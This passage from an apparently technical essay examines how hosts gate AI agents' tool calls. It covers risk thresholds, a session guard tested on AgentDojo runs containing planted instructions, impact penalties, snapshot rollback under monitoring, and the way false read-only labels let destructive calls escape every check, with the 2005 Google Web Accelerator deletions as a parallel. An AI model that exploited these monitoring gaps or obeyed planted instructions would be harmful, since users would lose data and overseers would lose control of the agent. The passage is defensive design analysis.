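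*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should carry out a tool call, separately estimates the probability that the agent has made an error and the severity of the consequences, then multiplies the two. Each tool has a starting severity based on facts such as whether it can write data or transfer money, and the estimate also accounts for the size of the particular call, including how many records it affects. If the product exceeds a threshold, the agent is not allowed to carry out the call directly.

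*CASEL* uses reversibility to determine what the agent can do instead, not to adjust the size of the risk. The agent can always verify the facts, ask for clarification or abandon the call. It can try the call in a sandbox only if the change is reversible or the tool offers a dry run, and it can seek approval for compensable and irreversible actions. This suits uncertain labels, because a host can often check a label it doubts without interrupting anyone.

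### A host that takes account of earlier calls

A rule based on labels judges each call separately, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's session guard becomes stricter once an agent has read data. They compared the guard with simpler rules on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some tasks contain planted instructions.

| Rule | Harmful actions needing approval, out of 29 | Approvals needed in harmless runs |
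|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The researchers classified the benchmarks' functions themselves, so the rule about writes did not depend on the tool developers' labels. The rule therefore approximates a host whose read-only labels are all accurate, and it still missed 11 of the 29 harmful actions. Better labelling under MCP's current definitions would not have caught them, because they were web requests, which do read from the web.

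As the last row shows, the guard's entire advantage depends on treating web requests as possible leaks. All 11 extra cases come from one part of AgentDojo, its simulated workplace chat service. The result is therefore evidence for that one precaution rather than for session guards in general.

The extra approvals were also concentrated in one domain. Across all the harmless runs, the guard needed about 0.5% more approvals than the write rule, but in the simulated chat service it needed 47 instead of 34, an increase of 38%. It needed slightly fewer in AgentDojo's office tasks, which offset part of that increase, and the same number in the other domains. An agent that often reads private messages and then browses the web is likely to see an increase closer to 38%.

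### Labels as the starting value of an impact penalty

An impact penalty based on relative reachability requires a model of the environment's states. A host without one could start from the label:

$$\hat d = P(\text{permanent}\mid\text{label})\,d_{\text{perm}} + P(\text{restorable}\mid\text{label})\,d_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the provisional penalty, and the two values of $d$ are the penalties for a permanent change and a restorable one. In the earlier trash-folder example, the penalties were 0.63 for deleting a file permanently and 0.03 for moving it to the trash.

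Suppose an agent wants to call a `delete_file` tool marked closed-world and destructive, and the host doesn't know whether the tool uses the trash. In the draft ratings, 82% of tools with those labels were not simply restorable. Treating them all as permanent gives a starting penalty of 0.82 × 0.63 + 0.18 × 0.03, or about 0.52. The host can then replace this figure when it learns more:

| What the host knows | Penalty |
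|---|---|
| The tool is marked closed-world and destructive | 0.52 |
| A check shows that the file will go to the trash | 0.03 |
| A check shows that the deletion will be permanent | 0.63 |
| The tool is wrongly marked read-only, and nobody has checked | 0.02 |

The starting value matters less if the host can check with little effort, and it has several ways to do so. A dry run shows the intended change before it happens, but the server carries it out, so a dishonest server could falsify the result as easily as the label. Comparing the folder before and after a call gives more independent evidence, but only after the change, so it mainly improves the estimate for the tool's next call. The state check in *POLAR* can correct a declared undo before the call.

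A snapshot can provide evidence and also make a change reversible. *Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling agents, saves the affected data before any action classified as destructive or irreversible, such as overwriting a file or writing to a database. If a user or a monitoring system later finds the action harmful, the software restores the saved version. Restoring data cannot recall an email or undo any other effect outside the system.

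Snapshots would not necessarily spare users many prompts. In Waghmare and Sufi's recorded runs, agents added text to files 59 times, and 15 of these changes met the researchers' conditions for saving a private copy first. All 15 simulated copies restored the file exactly, but 14 of them came from runs with planted instructions. In harmless runs, the session guard's total approvals fell only from 1,904 to 1,903.

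A false read-only label can prevent all of these checks. The calculation above gives such a tool a penalty of 0.034 × 0.63, or about 0.02. If the host investigates only calls with a penalty above 0.1, it won't request a dry run, save a copy or compare the folder afterwards. The tool deletes the file, the host has no record of a change, and the next call gets the same low penalty. A false warning is easier to correct, because it prompts the host to run a check that would reveal the error.

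A host can reduce this problem by checking some calls at random regardless of their labels. Suppose it checks 5% of calls to tools marked read-only, and one of those tools deletes a file on every call. The host has about a 92% chance of catching that tool within its first 50 calls, but only a 5% chance of checking the first deletion. Where copies take little time and storage, as with small text files, the host would do better to save one before every call.

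### The web's earlier experience with "safe" requests

Web developers have long used a label similar to `readOnlyHint`. Every request to a website has a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. Clicking an ordinary link sends a GET request. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that defines these methods, classes GET as "safe", meaning that the user is not requesting any change. This lets search engines follow links, and browsers load pages in advance, on the assumption that this will cause no harm.

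HTTP's definition of a safe request is looser than some of the rules for MCP tools. A GET request can still count as safe if the site logs it, but OpenAI's directory does not accept a read-only label on a tool that writes logs. As with MCP's hints, the protocol does not check that a request's method matches what the site's code does. If a developer writes a link that deletes a page, the browser will send a GET request, as it would for any other link.

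Many developers did this, and in May 2005 some of their users lost data. Google had released Web Accelerator, a program that loaded the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a blog post from the software company 37signals, reported that users' pages in the company's Backpack application were disappearing because the accelerator was following links such as "delete this". It also bypassed the pop-ups that asked users to confirm a deletion, much as an MCP server can't ask the user a question when the host doesn't support elicitation. Passwords didn't prevent the deletions, because the program ran on the computers of people who had already logged in. In the comments, one reader reported losing important sales leads from a company database.

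People disagreed about who was to blame. Some commenters argued that the sites had broken the web's rules by using GET for deletions. David Heinemeier Hansson, a developer at 37signals, replied that many developers considered it acceptable to break the rule behind a login, where automatic software had not previously gone. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that under the standard then in force, GET only "SHOULD NOT" cause changes, which allows exceptions for good reasons.

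Google relied on the same rule. *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005), a message sent to WordPress developers that October, quotes the company's explanation that the program loaded only links that "should have no side effects". Google said the program also skipped encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark, which often marks a request with extra instructions. W3C's *Safe interactions*, from a 2004 talk by the web's standards body, had already warned that search engines might follow links that charge a credit card or subscribe someone to a mailing list.

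The delete links had been mislabelled all along, but this did little harm until software began acting on the label on pages that require a login. Wrong hints in MCP may likewise be doing little harm for now. Few of the hosts that Yao and colleagues studied use the hints, so an author can publish a wrong one without anyone noticing. If many hosts all started skipping prompts for tools labelled read-only at the same time, users could discover many errors by losing data.

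The web standard now requires a site's owner to block any unsafe action that a link could trigger through a GET request. Even so, browsers don't load arbitrary links in advance, because loading a logout link would sign the visitor out, as dri.es' *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching* explains. Chrome for Developers' *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* describes separate instructions that a site's developers can write to specify which links Chrome may load early, excluding administration pages and links that add something to a shopping basket. Developers who write these instructions know what the browser will do with them, which was not true of those who put a deletion behind an ordinary link.
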